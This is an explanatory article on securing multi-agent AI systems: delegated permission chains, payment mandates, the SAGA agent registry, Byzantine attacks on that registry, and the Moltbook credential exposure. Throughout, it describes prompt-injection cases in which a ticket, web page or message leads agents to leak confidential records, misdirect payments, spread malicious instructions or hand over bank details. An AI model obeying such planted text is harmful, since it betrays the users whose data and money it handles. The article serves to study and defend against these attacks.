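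According to iXBT, Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a kind of prompt injection. The attack does begin that way, since the first of Mohiuddin's four steps is an injected instruction. A new name is useful only if crossing between protocols calls for a different defence, and in one respect it does. Fixing a single tool or protocol still leaves the second agent unable to tell where its task came from.

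### The confused deputy

Costello's test and Mohiuddin's pattern share the same fault, which is that this information is missing. The last agent cannot check where the request came from, yet it acts on it with its own authority or authority borrowed from a trusted user, which makes it a confused deputy.

Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in a 1988 article about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user without access to the folder asked the compiler to save some output and gave the name of the billing file as the destination. The compiler overwrote the billing records. It was allowed to write to the folder, and the user was allowed to choose a file name, but nothing checked whether the user was allowed to write to the chosen file.

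Like the compiler, the record-editing agent in Costello's test had privileges that its instructor lacked. It had the administrator's privileges, but its instructions came from someone who had almost none. Checks on the agent's identity and on the administrator's right to read the confidential ticket would both have passed. Infobae points out that such attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing exactly what its makers designed it to do.

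Training agents to be more suspicious of their peers might help, given how readily models obey them, but an agent would still have to guess which requests were genuine. The rule of thumb that David C passes on is stricter. In Costello's test, it would have reduced the agents' privileges to the ordinary user's as soon as they read the ticket, so their attempt to open the other ticket would have failed. But an agent often needs more access than the person whose text it reads. For instance, a help-desk agent may have to check other customers' tickets to see whether those customers have the same problem.

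Another way to avoid the confusion is to attach the authority to the request. When one agent asks another for help, it also sends a permission that covers only that job, and the second agent may use no other authority to do it. Under this rule, the compiler could not have written to the billing file, because the user had no permission to write to that file and so could not have sent one.

### Permissions that can only become narrower

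Digital signatures let a service check such a permission even after it has passed through several agents that the service doesn't trust. Suppose Alice asks her agent to book a room for her meeting with Bob. Her agent uses a booking agent, which in turn uses a payment agent. The process works like this:

1. Alice's phone writes a permission that says what her agent may do, identifies the agent by its public key, and signs the permission with Alice's private key.
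2. Her agent writes a second permission for the booking agent, with the same limits or tighter ones. It signs this permission with its own private key and attaches the first.
3. The booking agent does the same for the payment agent.
4. The payment agent signs its payment request and sends it to the payment service with all three permissions.
5. The service checks that Alice signed the first permission, and that each later one carries the signature of the agent named in the one before. It then checks that no agent loosened a limit, that the request satisfies every limit, and that the request comes from the agent named last.

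If the service finds a fault at any point, it refuses the payment. A compromised booking agent can write a broader permission than the one it received, but the service will reject it. The agent also can't remove Alice's limits from the chain, because the service needs her signature to accept the rest.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, write this rule in terms of sets. If the three permissions allow the sets of actions S₁, S₂ and S₃, the payment agent's maximum authority D satisfies

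D ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

The payment agent can therefore do only what all three permissions allow. Adding a link to the chain can remove permissions but never add any. Khan and Syed also require each request to rely on a single chain, so that an agent working for several people can't combine their permissions. For example, if Alice lets the payment agent pay a hotel and Carol lets it spend up to $5,000, the agent must not use the two permissions together to pay the hotel $5,000.

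The signature on the request protects against stolen permissions. Many systems use credentials that work for anyone who has a copy, but a permission tied to a key is useless to a thief who doesn't also have the private key. According to Khan and Syed, another 2026 paper, *Delegation Without Trust*, studies key-bound credentials together with enforcement by software outside the agents. SAGA's access control tokens also name the agent that may use them, and limit how many requests it can make and for how long.

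In Costello's test, a narrow permission would have stopped the attack even if both agents had followed the ticket's instructions. If the administrator's request had produced a permission only to read the new ticket and set its category, the first agent could have passed on no more than that, and the database would have refused to open the confidential ticket. But if the permission had let the agent do whatever the administrator could do, every signature would have been valid and the attack would have succeeded. The protection comes from fitting the permission to the task, and the signatures only prevent agents from changing it later.

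### A payment with a cap, a deadline and a named recipient

Signed permissions suit payments because a merchant, a bank and a customer may later disagree about what the customer authorised. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, calls these permissions "mandates". In the version announced then, a cart mandate recorded the user's approval of particular goods at a particular price. For purchases an agent would make while the user was away, the user signed an intent mandate setting the conditions in advance. A separate payment mandate showed the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

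Alice wants the room booked while she is travelling, so she signs her conditions in advance, as with an intent mandate. She allows up to $300, payable to a company called Harbour Rooms by 5 pm on Friday. Suppose also that each agent can pass on a narrower version, as in the steps above:

| Permission | Spending cap | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Alice to her agent | $300 | Friday, 5 pm | Harbour Rooms |
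| From her agent to the booking agent | $250 | Thursday, noon | Harbour Rooms |
| From the booking agent to the payment agent | $220 | Wednesday, 6 pm | Harbour Rooms |

The payment service would treat requests from the payment agent as follows:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $210 to Harbour Rooms on Wednesday at 3 pm | Accepted | It satisfies all three permissions |
| $240 to Harbour Rooms on Wednesday at 3 pm | Refused | Alice's cap allows it, but the payment agent's own cap is $220 |
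| $210 to a different company on Wednesday at 3 pm | Refused | The recipient is wrong |
| $210 to Harbour Rooms on Thursday at 9 am | Refused | The payment agent's permission has expired |
| $400 to Harbour Rooms, with a new permission for $400 from the booking agent | Refused | The booking agent could pass on no more than $250 |

If a web page tells the booking agent to send a deposit to a stranger's account, and the booking agent and the payment agent both obey, the service still refuses the payment. It does not need to judge whether the web page was honest or the agents behaved sensibly.

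A spending cap needs one more check, because payments that are each under the cap can together exceed it. The payment agent could send two payments of $210, each within its limits, and spend $420 of Alice's money. The booking agent could also give two payment agents $220 each without breaking the rule that every permission must be narrower than the one it came from. The payment service therefore has to keep a running total of everything spent under Alice's original permission. If she could use several payment services, they would need to share that total or divide the cap among them. Limits on deadlines and recipients don't need a running total, because each payment can be checked against them separately.

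Alice still has to trust the payment service to perform these checks and keep an accurate total. The service must also have the correct bank account for Harbour Rooms, because a signed name doesn't protect her if an attacker can attach that name to another account. She relies just as much on her phone. If her agent drafts the permission after reading a malicious web page, the phone must show her the actual recipient and cap before she signs, and she must read them.

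Tight limits can also delay purchases that the user would approve. If Harbour Rooms raises its price to $305, the agents can't book the room until Alice signs a new permission. If she is on a plane and can't sign, she may lose the room. If this happens often, people will probably start signing looser limits, which give less protection.

### Agents that are compromised after receiving authority

A permission reflects what its signer knew when signing it. Suppose the booking agent gives the payment agent a valid permission, and an attacker then takes control of the booking agent on Tuesday. On Wednesday, all the signatures still match and the payment agent may be working correctly, but the attacker can tell the payment agent to pay Harbour Rooms for a room that Alice doesn't need.

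Agent-ZTA is a 2026 design by Khan and Syed for this situation. It separates the most that an agent may do under its chain of permissions, D, from what it may do at a particular time, E(t). The basic rule is

E(t) ⊆ D

New security information can therefore remove an agent's permission to take an action and later restore it, but it can never permit an action that the original permissions didn't cover.

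When the payment agent requests a payment, a separate program decides whether to allow it. The program first confirms the agent's identity and chain, and checks that the payment lies within D. It then works out which agents earlier in the chain matter for this kind of action and looks up their latest security reports, which classify each agent as normal, degraded or compromised. If any of these reports is missing or out of date, the program refuses the request. Otherwise it applies the company's policy and returns a decision, which a gate in front of the payment service carries out. No language model takes part in the decision, so a persuasive message can't change it.

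The policy can restrict some actions more than others. If the booking agent is degraded, for example, the payment agent might still be able to look up prices but not pay. Warnings can also travel up the chain. If the payment agent opens a poisoned invoice and a monitor notices, the booking agent loses some of its powers for Alice's booking but serves its other customers as usual. For serious cases, Khan and Syed propose a "jail" mode, in which the agents on the affected job might be allowed only to read approved material. The jail only refuses the agents' requests, so isolating their software requires a separate sandbox.

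Refusing requests when a report is missing protects integrity but reduces availability. An attacker can't get a payment approved by blocking reports, but can stop legitimate payments. The design also can't reverse a payment that went through before the warning arrived.

Agent-ZTA relies on a separate monitor to report that an agent is compromised, and an attack that the monitor misses goes through in the situations the design is meant for. Costello's test suggests that this could happen often, since the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on. A company that adopts the design must also trust the program that makes the decisions, the gate that enforces them, the policy and the records of who delegated what to whom. Khan and Syed assume that attackers control none of these, and their guarantees don't cover tools that an agent can reach without going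 through the gate.

The design is a specification, and Khan and Syed report no measurements. They work through several cases by hand, such as one in which an agent may still read a file but not write to it after an earlier agent becomes degraded. The results in these cases follow from the rules and don't show how many attacks the system would stop or how much delay it would add. Khan and Syed propose comparing their design with a system that checks only the requesting agent, given the same permissions and tools. The comparison would record which actions each system blocked, whether unrelated jobs could continue, and how long decisions took.

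Khan and Syed also acknowledge that much of Agent-ZTA builds on existing work. For example, *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) examines how permissions pass through a whole workflow and how their validity changes over time. An existing policy system could in principle make the same decisions as Agent-ZTA if it received reports about the earlier agents. Khan and Syed's contribution is a set of rules for which agents' problems should affect which requests, and they leave open whether it does better than a well-configured existing system.

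### Harm within the permission

An agent can do harm without exceeding any limit. Harbour Rooms might have a suitable room for $120 and another for $215, and text on its website might lead the booking agent to choose the expensive one. The recipient is right, the price is below the cap and the deadline hasn't passed, so the payment service accepts the request and Alice pays $95 more than she needed to. The agents might also book the wrong day, or a room with too few chairs for the meeting.

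The same would have been true in Costello's test. If the agent had only had permission to read the new ticket and set its category, it couldn't have leaked anyone's data. But text in the ticket could still have led it to mark a trivial complaint as an emergency, or a report of a break-in as a request for a new keyboard. Setting the category was the agent's job, so any permissions that let it do that job would also have let it choose the wrong category.

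Actions that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. For example, an agent that is allowed to read Alice's calendar and write to Bob's agent can send Bob's agent the whole calendar. Costello's email attack combined reading and sending in the same way. A service that checks one request at a time allows both the read and the message because each is permitted. Khan and Syed cite *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) on the risks of combining individually permissible actions. One remedy is to withhold one of the two permissions, for example by giving the agent a list of free slots instead of access to the calendar.

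Limits can also cover more of what the user wants. Alice could specify a room for twelve people on Tuesday afternoon as well as the price and the recipient, and the service could refuse a booking that didn't match. Khan and Syed mention a protocol for withdrawals that works on this principle. Even after establishing who is asking, it separately checks the purpose and effects of the transaction. But the service can check only what it has reliable information about. If Harbour Rooms lists a room for three as a room for twelve, the booking will still match Alice's conditions.

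Alice could instead approve the final booking herself, as with a cart mandate. She would probably notice if the day was wrong, but not if the room cost $95 more than one she never saw. She would also have to be available, which defeats much of the purpose of sending an agent. If she approves dozens of purchases a week, she may stop reading them closely.

Signatures still help after a bad purchase because they show which agent passed on which permission. If the payment went to the wrong company, Alice could prove that she never authorised it. But if she paid too much for a room within her limits, Harbour Rooms could use the same records against her to show that she had agreed in advance to any price up to $300.

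## SAGA: a registry that introduces agents but does not carry their messages

Signed permissions limit what an agent can do, but they don't determine which other agents may contact it. Bob's agent doesn't need to hear from most of the agents that could find it, and every message it reads could contain a planted instruction. In SAGA, a design from Northeastern University, Bob decides in advance which agents may contact his and how often. A central registry called the Provider applies his decision when another agent asks for an introduction. After an introduction, the two agents talk directly.

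*SAGA* appeared in April 2025, and its designers presented a later version at the NDSS security conference in 2026. Besides limiting trust, they wanted users to control their own agents from installation to shutdown, but not to be able to remove anyone else's. They also wanted a compromised agent to have little time to do harm. The protection had to add little delay and leave agents able to finish their tasks.

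The designers considered distributing the registry among many parties but chose a central one. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol had no registry when it appeared in 2025, and *SAGA* points out that the protocol also had no way to enforce a user's policy on contact.

### Registering users and agents

Alice registers herself before registering her agent. She uses her email address as her identifier and chooses a passphrase. Her computer generates a key pair for signing, and a certificate authority issues a certificate linking the public key to her address. She then sends her address, passphrase and certificate to the Provider over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The Provider asks an outside identity service to confirm that she is a real person, so that an agent can't open an account for itself. The Provider stores her certificate and a hash of the passphrase, a scrambled form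 that is hard to reverse.

She can now register her agent. Its full name combines her address with a name she picks, such as `alice@company.com:calendar_agent`. She also gives the device it runs on and the network address where it accepts connections. Her computer generates three kinds of key pair for it:

- a TLS key pair, with its own certificate, for encrypted connections
- a long-term access control key pair, which ties any access the agent obtains to that agent
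- a batch of one-time key pairs, each of which another agent can use once to open contact

Alice signs a record containing her agent's name, its network address, its public TLS and access control keys, and the Provider's public key. She separately signs each public one-time key along with the agent's name. The Provider receives all of this and her contact policy, while the private keys stay with the agent. The Provider checks the signatures and confirms that no other agent has the same name or network address, then signs the record too. The agent can later show this signature to prove it is registered.

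### Contact policies and one-time keys

Bob registers the same way. His contact policy is a list of rules, each pairing a pattern for agents' names with a budget of one-time keys. The policy below adapts an example from *SAGA*. An asterisk matches any text.

| Agents that may make contact | One-time keys for each agent |
|---|---|
| `alice@company.com:calendar_agent` | 15 |
| `*@company.com:calendar_agent` | 10 |
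| `*@company.com:*` | 25 |
| `carol@mail.com:*` | 100 |

Alice's calendar agent matches the first three rules. The Provider applies the most specific one, so her agent gets 15 keys. Her colleagues' calendar agents get 10 each. An agent that matches no rule gets none. Bob can block an agent by adding a rule that names it and sets its budget to −1. He can change the policy or upload more keys at any time.

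The Provider keeps a separate count for each pair of agents, but all the keys come from the batch that Bob uploaded, so generous budgets can cause trouble. In an example from a copy of the installation guide for *SAGA*'s public code, a user uploads ten keys and lets every agent have up to ten. One stranger could take the whole batch, and nobody else could initiate contact until the user uploaded more.

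### How Alice's agent reaches Bob's

When Alice asks for a meeting with Bob, the agents go through these steps:

1. Alice's agent connects to the Provider and asks to contact Bob's agent.
2. The Provider checks Bob's policy and the number of keys that Alice's agent has left. It sends her agent Bob's certificate, his agent's signed record and one public one-time key, then lowers the count by one.
3. Alice's agent checks the certificate, and checks Bob's signatures on the record and the one-time key.
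4. It connects directly to Bob's agent over TLS, and each agent checks the other's certificate.
5. It sends Bob's agent the one-time key and its own record with the Provider's signature.
6. Bob's agent checks both. The two agents then each calculate the same secret key.
7. Bob's agent creates an access control token, encrypts it with the secret key and sends it to Alice's agent.
8. Alice's agent attaches the token to each request, and Bob's agent checks it every time.

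Alice's agent returns to the Provider only when its token has expired or run out of requests.

In step 6, the agents obtain the same secret without sending it to each other. They use a method called Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Everyone knows a large prime number p and another number g. Alice's agent has a private access control key a, and its public key is gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. Bob's agent has a private one-time key b, with the public key gᵇ mod p. Each agent raises the other's public key to the power of its own private key:

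(gᵇ)ᵃ mod p = (gᵃ)ᵇ mod p

For example, suppose p is 23, g is 5, and the private keys are 7 for Alice's agent and 3 for Bob's. The public keys are then 17 and 10. Alice's agent calculates 10⁷ mod 23, Bob's calculates 17³ mod 23, and both get 14. An eavesdropper could find the private keys by trial and error here, but not with numbers of realistic size. SAGA's prototype uses a variant of the method with 256-bit keys and turns the shared number into an encryption key.

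The token that Bob's agent encrypts with this key has five fields:

| Field | Purpose | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | Makes each token different | Nobody separately |
| Time of issue | Records when Bob's agent created the token | Nobody separately |
| Expiry time | Ends access at a set time | Bob's agent, on every request |
| Maximum number of requests | Ends access after a set amount of use | Bob's agent, which keeps the count |
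| Public access control key of Alice's agent | Ties the token to that agent | Bob's agent, on every request |

The Provider doesn't take part in these checks. Even if it goes offline, the agents can continue until the token runs out.

### What the Provider can see

The Provider has each user's email address and each agent's name, device, network address and public keys. It can read every contact policy, and it sees which agents ask to contact which others, and when. It does not see the agents' messages, tokens or private keys.

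This metadata can be revealing, and a contact policy can expose a planned contact before either agent asks for an introduction. *SAGA* accepts this risk by treating the Provider as possibly honest-but-curious.

Shorter tokens make this record more detailed. If each request needed its own token, the Provider would learn the time of every request between the two agents. If each token covers 100 requests, the Provider might learn only the time of the first. Bob therefore has to balance how much the Provider learns against how much harm a compromised peer can do.

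### Why the Provider can't simply swap the keys

A Provider that wanted to read the messages could try to put itself between the agents. When Alice's agent asks for Bob's, the Provider could send a record with its own network address and keys. But Alice's agent would check the record against Bob's signature, which the Provider can't produce without Bob's private key. The Provider could invent a new key pair and claim that it was Bob's, but then it would need a certificate linking the new public key to Bob's address. An independent certificate authority should refuse to issue one.

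An honest-but-curious Provider wouldn't attempt any of this, so the signatures protect Alice from a Provider that behaves worse than the threat model assumes, unless it also controls the certificate authority.

*SAGA*'s protocol calls for an external certificate authority, but the prototype ran one as part of the Provider. Such a Provider could certify its own key as Bob's and use it to sign a false record and false one-time keys, which would pass every check by Alice's agent. If it also impersonated Alice to Bob's agent in the same way, it could relay messages between the two agents and read or change them.

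The public code runs the certificate authority and the Provider as separate servers. According to the installation guide, an operator starts the certificate authority first, and the Provider then obtains its certificate from it. This separation helps only if different people control the two servers, because a company running both, or an intruder who broke into both, could still carry out the attack.

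The guide also tells the operator to publish the certificate authority's files, including the one ending in `.key`, and suggests using a simple web server. The guide says that users' `.key` files hold private keys. If the certificate authority's `.key` file does too, anyone who could reach the server could download its private key and issue certificates in anyone's name. That may not matter for an experiment on one computer, but a company would have to change this step before using the software with real agents.

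Alice could also compare Bob's public key with him in person, or her agent could remember the key from an earlier meeting and warn her if it changed. Neither check is part of the protocol, which relies on the certificate authority to confirm who owns each key. *SAGA* relies on the Provider to apply the contact policies. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* shows that a dishonest Provider could hand out one-time keys that Bob's policy forbids, even if the certificate authority is honest.

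### How many requests a compromised agent can send

Suppose Alice's agent reads a malicious web page and starts following an attacker's instructions. It has a budget of 15 one-time keys for Bob's agent, and each one leads to a token for at most 10 requests. The most it can send is

15 keys × 10 requests per key = 150 requests

After that, Alice's agent can't contact Bob's until Bob renews its access. If Bob's software renews access automatically whenever the keys run out, the limit no longer protects him.

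A thief who steals a token can use it only with the private keys of Alice's agent, because Bob's agent checks that the sender matches the key in the token. With those keys, the thief can send at most 10 requests on that token, or fewer if Alice's agent has already used some. An attacker who controls Alice's agent has the keys and can also use them to ask the Provider for more one-time keys until Bob blocks the agent.

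Blocking an agent may not take effect immediately. *SAGA* states that a token stops working when the user removes its holder from the contact policy. But the Provider holds that policy, and Bob's agent doesn't consult it when checking a token. Unless Bob also tells his agent to refuse Alice's, her agent could use up the token it already has.

A compromised agent might also have collected several one-time keys in advance. The Provider hands out one at a time, but the April 2025 protocol does not require an agent to use one key before asking for the next. The agent could take all 15 in quick succession and exchange them for tokens later, after Bob had blocked it at the Provider. The limit of 150 would still hold, but blocking the agent might not lower it.

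The limit also applies separately to each pair of agents, so if 30 other users have given Alice's agent the same budget, an attacker who controls it can send 4,500 requests in total. If Bob's policy lets in everyone at a company and an attacker compromises many of their agents, Bob's only overall limit is the number of keys he uploaded. With 100 keys at 10 requests each, the attacker can send him at most 1,000 requests, however many agents they control.

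These limits protect the agent that receives the first contact. When Alice's agent contacts Bob's, the Provider checks Bob's policy but not Alice's. If Bob's agent is compromised, Alice's budgets don't stop it from putting harmful text in its replies. Her protection is that her agent chose whom to contact and can stop sending requests.

### The delay from asking for permission

Each time a token runs out, Alice's agent has to contact the Provider and the agents have to repeat the cryptography. *SAGA* models the total delay c for m requests as

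c(m) = (RTT + t) × ⌈m ÷ Q⌉

RTT, the round-trip time, is how long it takes to send the Provider a message and get an answer back. The time for the cryptography is t, and Q is the number of requests each token allows. The brackets mean rounding up, because an agent that needs two and a half tokens has to get three.

The designers measured t at 7 ms. If the round trip takes 150 ms and each token covers 10 requests, then 100 requests need 10 tokens. The total delay is 157 ms × 10, or 1.57 seconds, which comes to 15.7 ms per request. Other token sizes give very different results:

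| Requests per token | Delay for 100 requests | Delay per request | One-time keys needed | Most requests possible with 15 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 s | 157 ms | 100 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.57 s | 15.7 ms | 10 | 150 |
| 100 | 0.157 s | 1.57 ms | 1 | 1,500 |

With one request per token, a compromised agent could send only 15 requests, but an honest agent that needed 100 couldn't finish its work. Tokens that allow more requests solve that problem and reduce the delay, but they also let an attacker send more.

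The designers applied the formula to measured internet delays between the United States, Europe and Asia. With the Provider on the US west coast, the delay was typically under 25 ms per request once a token covered four or five requests. The formula probably understates the delay, because it counts only the trip to the Provider. Alice's agent must also ask Bob's agent for the token and wait for it. If that takes another 150 ms, getting each new token takes 307 ms instead of 157 ms.

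Short-lived tokens also give the Provider more work. The 2026 conference slides for *SAGA* report that a Provider could serve about 270 million agents if it divided its records among seven groups of servers, and give a sustained load of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 requests a minute. These figures are consistent if each agent renews its token once a day. If agents renewed every hour, the same servers would support only about 11 million.

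### Eight attacks on the prototype

The designers built eight hostile agents to check that the prototype enforced its rules. With Bob's agent as the target, the results were as follows:

| What the hostile agent did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tried to connect without a valid TLS certificate | Bob's agent refused the connection |
| Connected without a one-time key or token | Bob's agent ended the session |
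| Used a token that had expired or run out of requests | Bob's agent ended the session |
| Posed as another agent, using that agent's public details and the Provider's signature on them | The signature did not match the hostile agent's own details |
| Used a token that Bob's agent had issued to someone else | Bob's agent noticed that the sender was not the token's holder |
| Asked to contact Bob's agent although his policy did not allow it | The Provider refused to give it a one-time key |
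| Tried to register copies of itself | It could not pass the check for a human user |
| Used its own valid token | Bob's agent accepted its requests until the token ran out |

In each of the first seven tests, the hostile agent lacked something the protocol required, so the protocol determined the right outcome. The tests show that the software followed the protocol's rules. They are less informative about whether the rules themselves are flawed, for example whether an agent can collect one-time keys before a user blocks it.

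According to the slides, the designers also wrote a formal model of the protocol and analysed it with two verification programs, Verifpal and ProVerif. They proved that agents can authenticate each other and keep their messages secret from an attacker who can intercept and forge messages on the network but can't break the cryptography. The conference version of *SAGA* accordingly claims "formal security guarantees" in its abstract. These proofs are stronger evidence than the eight tests for the properties they cover, but a proof about a model doesn't rule out errors in the software.

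In the last test, the hostile agent stopped only when it ran out of requests, yet the slides list all eight attacks as successfully mitigated. A trusted peer would carry out the same attack after reading a malicious web page, and its certificate, registration and token would all be valid.

### Three tasks and the 0.6% claim

The designers also had pairs of honest agents perform three ordinary tasks with invented data. Two calendar agents arranged a meeting, two email agents put together an expense report, and two writing agents wrote a blog post on AI and privacy. All three pairs succeeded. SAGA does not change what the agents write to each other, so it was unlikely to make them fail.

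For the timings, the designers placed one agent in Asia, the other in Europe and the Provider on the US west coast, and allowed ten requests per token. The last column divides the time that SAGA added by the total time:

| Task | Language model | Model's time | Network time without SAGA | Time added by SAGA | SAGA's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.001 s | 0.791 s | 0.165 s | 0.32% |
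| Expense report | GPT-4.1 | 26.862 s | 1.319 s | 0.165 s | 0.58% |
| Blog post | Qwen-2.5 | 363.563 s | 1.319 s | 0.165 s | 0.05% |

*SAGA* states that the protocol accounted for less than 0.6% of the time needed for "the fastest calendar task". Its figures suggest that this refers to the expense report, which took a little over half as long as the meeting and had a share of 0.58%, compared with 0.32% for the meeting. The protocol's share of the total time was below 0.6% for all three tasks. The slides instead compare the delay with the language model's time alone, which puts the expense report at 0.61%, just above the limit they give.

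The discrepancy hardly affects whether SAGA is fast enough. The added time was the same in every task, and it equals the time one token adds when a round trip takes 158 ms. SAGA's share of the total time is small mainly because the language models took so long to answer, so a faster model would make it larger. If the model's part of the expense report took 5 seconds instead of 27, SAGA's share would rise to about 2.5%, but the user would still wait only 0.165 seconds longer.

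### Assumptions about people and networks

SAGA's protection against copied agents depends on the identity service. Suppose Alice's agent copies itself and its keys to another computer. The Provider won't register the copy as a new agent, so the copy can act only under the original's name and shares the original's budget. If the copy could register under a new user, it might get its own budget.

The identity service therefore needs to limit each person to one account, as well as check that they are human. A person who can open five accounts under different email addresses could register an agent under each. If Bob's policy lets anyone have 15 keys, that person could send 750 requests instead of 150. *SAGA* requires every agent to register under a unique name and treats this as solving attacks that use multiple identities, but one person can still register several names. Bob is safer with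 a policy that names particular people or organisations, though he then has to add each new contact himself.

SAGA also assumes that users keep their passphrases secret and that attackers can't register agents in someone else's name. An attacker who learned Bob's passphrase could log in to the Provider as Bob and change his contact policy. The threat model also includes an attacker who persuades a user to add a hostile agent to their policy. SAGA can't detect this deception, so it gives the hostile agent the same limits as any other permitted contact.

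SAGA also assumes that every agent has a public address that other agents can reach directly. This is awkward for a design meant for personal devices, because phones and home computers often share an address behind a router that blocks incoming connections. Running the agent on a rented server would solve this, but the user would then have to trust the server's operator. A relay that forwards messages between agents would be another central provider, although with TLS between the agents it would handle only encrypted text.

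### Harmful messages from permitted agents

SAGA controls which agents may talk to each other, but not what they say. The slides list defence against prompt injection as a non-goal. The designers expect users to combine SAGA with other measures, such as software that defends against injected instructions or reduces the private data an agent can disclose.

*SAGA* argues that its limits would prevent a widespread outbreak of malicious instructions passing from agent to agent, because users could block infected agents and each agent could send only so many requests. But an outbreak may need very few requests. In Lupinacci and colleagues' experiments, one agent's request was enough to make another install malicious software. Suppose each agent may contact 20 others and send each of them 150 requests. If one malicious message is enough to take over an agent, the first agent can infect 20 others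 with 20 of its 3,000 permitted requests, and those 20 can then infect up to 400 more. The contact policies would slow the spread by restricting which agents each one can reach, but the request limits would do little to slow it.

A patient attacker can also collect information without exceeding the limits. *SAGA* reproduces a conversation in which two agents look for a time to meet. One turns down 9 am and the other turns down noon before they settle on 2 pm, and each refusal reveals when a user is busy. A 40-hour working week contains 80 half-hour slots, so a compromised agent could ask Bob's agent about every slot and still have 70 of its 150 requests left. It might need fewer requests, since Bob's agent could answer a question about the whole week.

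Here too, Bob would be protected if he gave his agent only a few free slots, and he could limit how many meeting times it suggests in one conversation. Both measures work on message content, so they have to be in Bob's agent or in software around it. The Provider can't apply them because it never sees the messages, which also protects Bob's privacy.

If Bob receives a harmful message, SAGA's certificates identify the agent that sent it and the user who registered that agent, so he knows whom to block and whom to ask. But the agents don't sign individual messages, so Bob may be unable to prove to anyone else what Alice's agent wrote. Alice may not know where the harmful instruction came from if her agent read it on a web page while looking for a meeting room.

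## What a compromised registry can do, and how replication and auditing limit it

SAGA's limits on contact work only if its Provider applies each user's contact policy honestly. In May 2026, Matthew Laws, Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru of Northeastern University published *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, which studies what happens when an attacker controls the Provider. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru also helped design SAGA. The three researchers expect companies to run the Provider in a public or private cloud, where a dishonest employee could take over part of it. In a public cloud, another customer could also do this by exploiting the shared hardware.

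### Sixteen attacks from inside the Provider

A large registry would run on several machines so it keeps working when one fails. SAGA's public code doesn't do this, so Laws and colleagues built a version that does. They split the Provider into a controller, which handles requests and applies contact policies, and a database, which stores the records. In each part, several copies follow a leader. If the leader stops responding, the other copies replace it, but they can't detect when a working leader is dishonest.

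The researchers carried out nine attacks from the controller and seven from the database. The attacks fall into six categories, and some do more lasting damage than others:

| What the attacker achieves | Attacks | Example | What a repair can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts a user out | 2 | The Provider alters Alice's passphrase as she registers, so she can't log in | Possibly nothing, because the bad record occupies the only account SAGA allows her |
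| Lets agents act without a traceable owner | 1 | The Provider skips the check that a new user is a real person | Traceability, but every user may have to prove their identity again |
| Copies private data | 2 | The Provider saves Alice's email address and passphrase for the attacker | Nothing |
| Stops users managing their agents | 2 | The Provider confirms that it has revoked an agent but does nothing | The correct settings, but not what happened in the meantime |
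| Allows forbidden contact | 4 | The Provider gives a hostile agent all of Bob's one-time keys | The policy, but not any data the hostile agent obtained |
| Blocks permitted contact | 5 | The database deletes Bob's one-time keys, so no new agent can reach his | Contact, but not work that failed because of the delay |

A user may not notice some of these attacks. When Bob blocks an agent, a compromised database can confirm the change but block a different agent instead. Bob might find out only when the agent he tried to block contacts him.

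The attack on one-time keys also removes SAGA's limit on how much a hostile agent can send. Even if Bob's policy forbids contact from Mallory's agent, a dishonest Provider can give that agent every key Bob has uploaded. The agent can use the keys later without contacting the Provider, so after the Provider is repaired, Bob would still have to discard the matching private keys to cancel them.

Bob's agent could keep its own copy of the policy and turn Mallory's agent away. But Laws and colleagues point out that Mallory would still have Bob's contact details and keys and could try again under another identity. A Provider that also skips the identity check could supply one that nobody could trace to Mallory.

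The operator of a compromised Provider repairs it by reinstalling the affected part from a trusted copy while users pause their agents. The repair can't recall information that an agent has already sent. In one sample conversation from the study, Mallory's agent asks for Bob's travel expenses and his bank account number "for reimbursement", and Bob's agent supplies both.

### An agent network with an open database

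In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and send each other private messages, exposed its users' credentials. Like a registry, it kept a record of every agent, its owner and its credentials. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change these records, as they describe in *Hacking Moltbook*.

Moltbook's website code contained a key to its database. Such a key is normally safe to publish, because separate rules determine which records each visitor may open. Moltbook hadn't set up those rules, so anyone with the key could open every record. The database held 1.5 million authentication tokens, each of which let its holder take over an agent's account. It also held 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included credentials for other services.

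Wiz told Moltbook about the exposed tokens at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook soon blocked access to them, but strangers could still edit posts, which the researchers confirmed by changing one. An attacker could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents would read. Moltbook made the last fix at 01:00, about three hours after the first report.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the data before then. However, an attacker could have found the key as easily as the Wiz researchers, who found it within minutes of browsing the site. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently.

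The same mistake would do less damage at a SAGA Provider, which has no private keys or messages to steal. But an attacker with write access to the database could rewrite contact policies, as in Laws and colleagues' attacks.

Moltbook also shows why SAGA checks that each user is a real person. About 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and a simple program could register millions more.

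### Requiring several machines to agree

As one defence, Laws and colleagues require several machines to agree on every change to the Provider's records. The system needs 2f + 1 machines in total to tolerate f that crash, or 3f + 1 to tolerate f that send false information. Tolerating one faulty machine therefore takes three machines in the first case and four in the second.

Three machines are enough to handle one crash because a change takes effect only once two of them have stored it. If one then fails, at least one of the remaining two still has the record. But suppose Bob blocks Mallory's agent, and the change is stored by machine 1 and machine 2, which is compromised, while machine 3 is slow to respond. If machine 1 then loses its connection, Mallory's request goes to the other two. Machine 2 falsely reports no block, machine 3 has not received the change, and Mallory's agent gets through.

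With four machines, at least three must store each change, and any later decision also needs three. Two groups of three chosen from four machines always have at least two members in common. At most one of those is dishonest, so at least one honest machine in the second group knows about the block. It can prove this with the signed votes that approved it. In general, each group has 2f + 1 members, and the smallest possible overlap between two groups is

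2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

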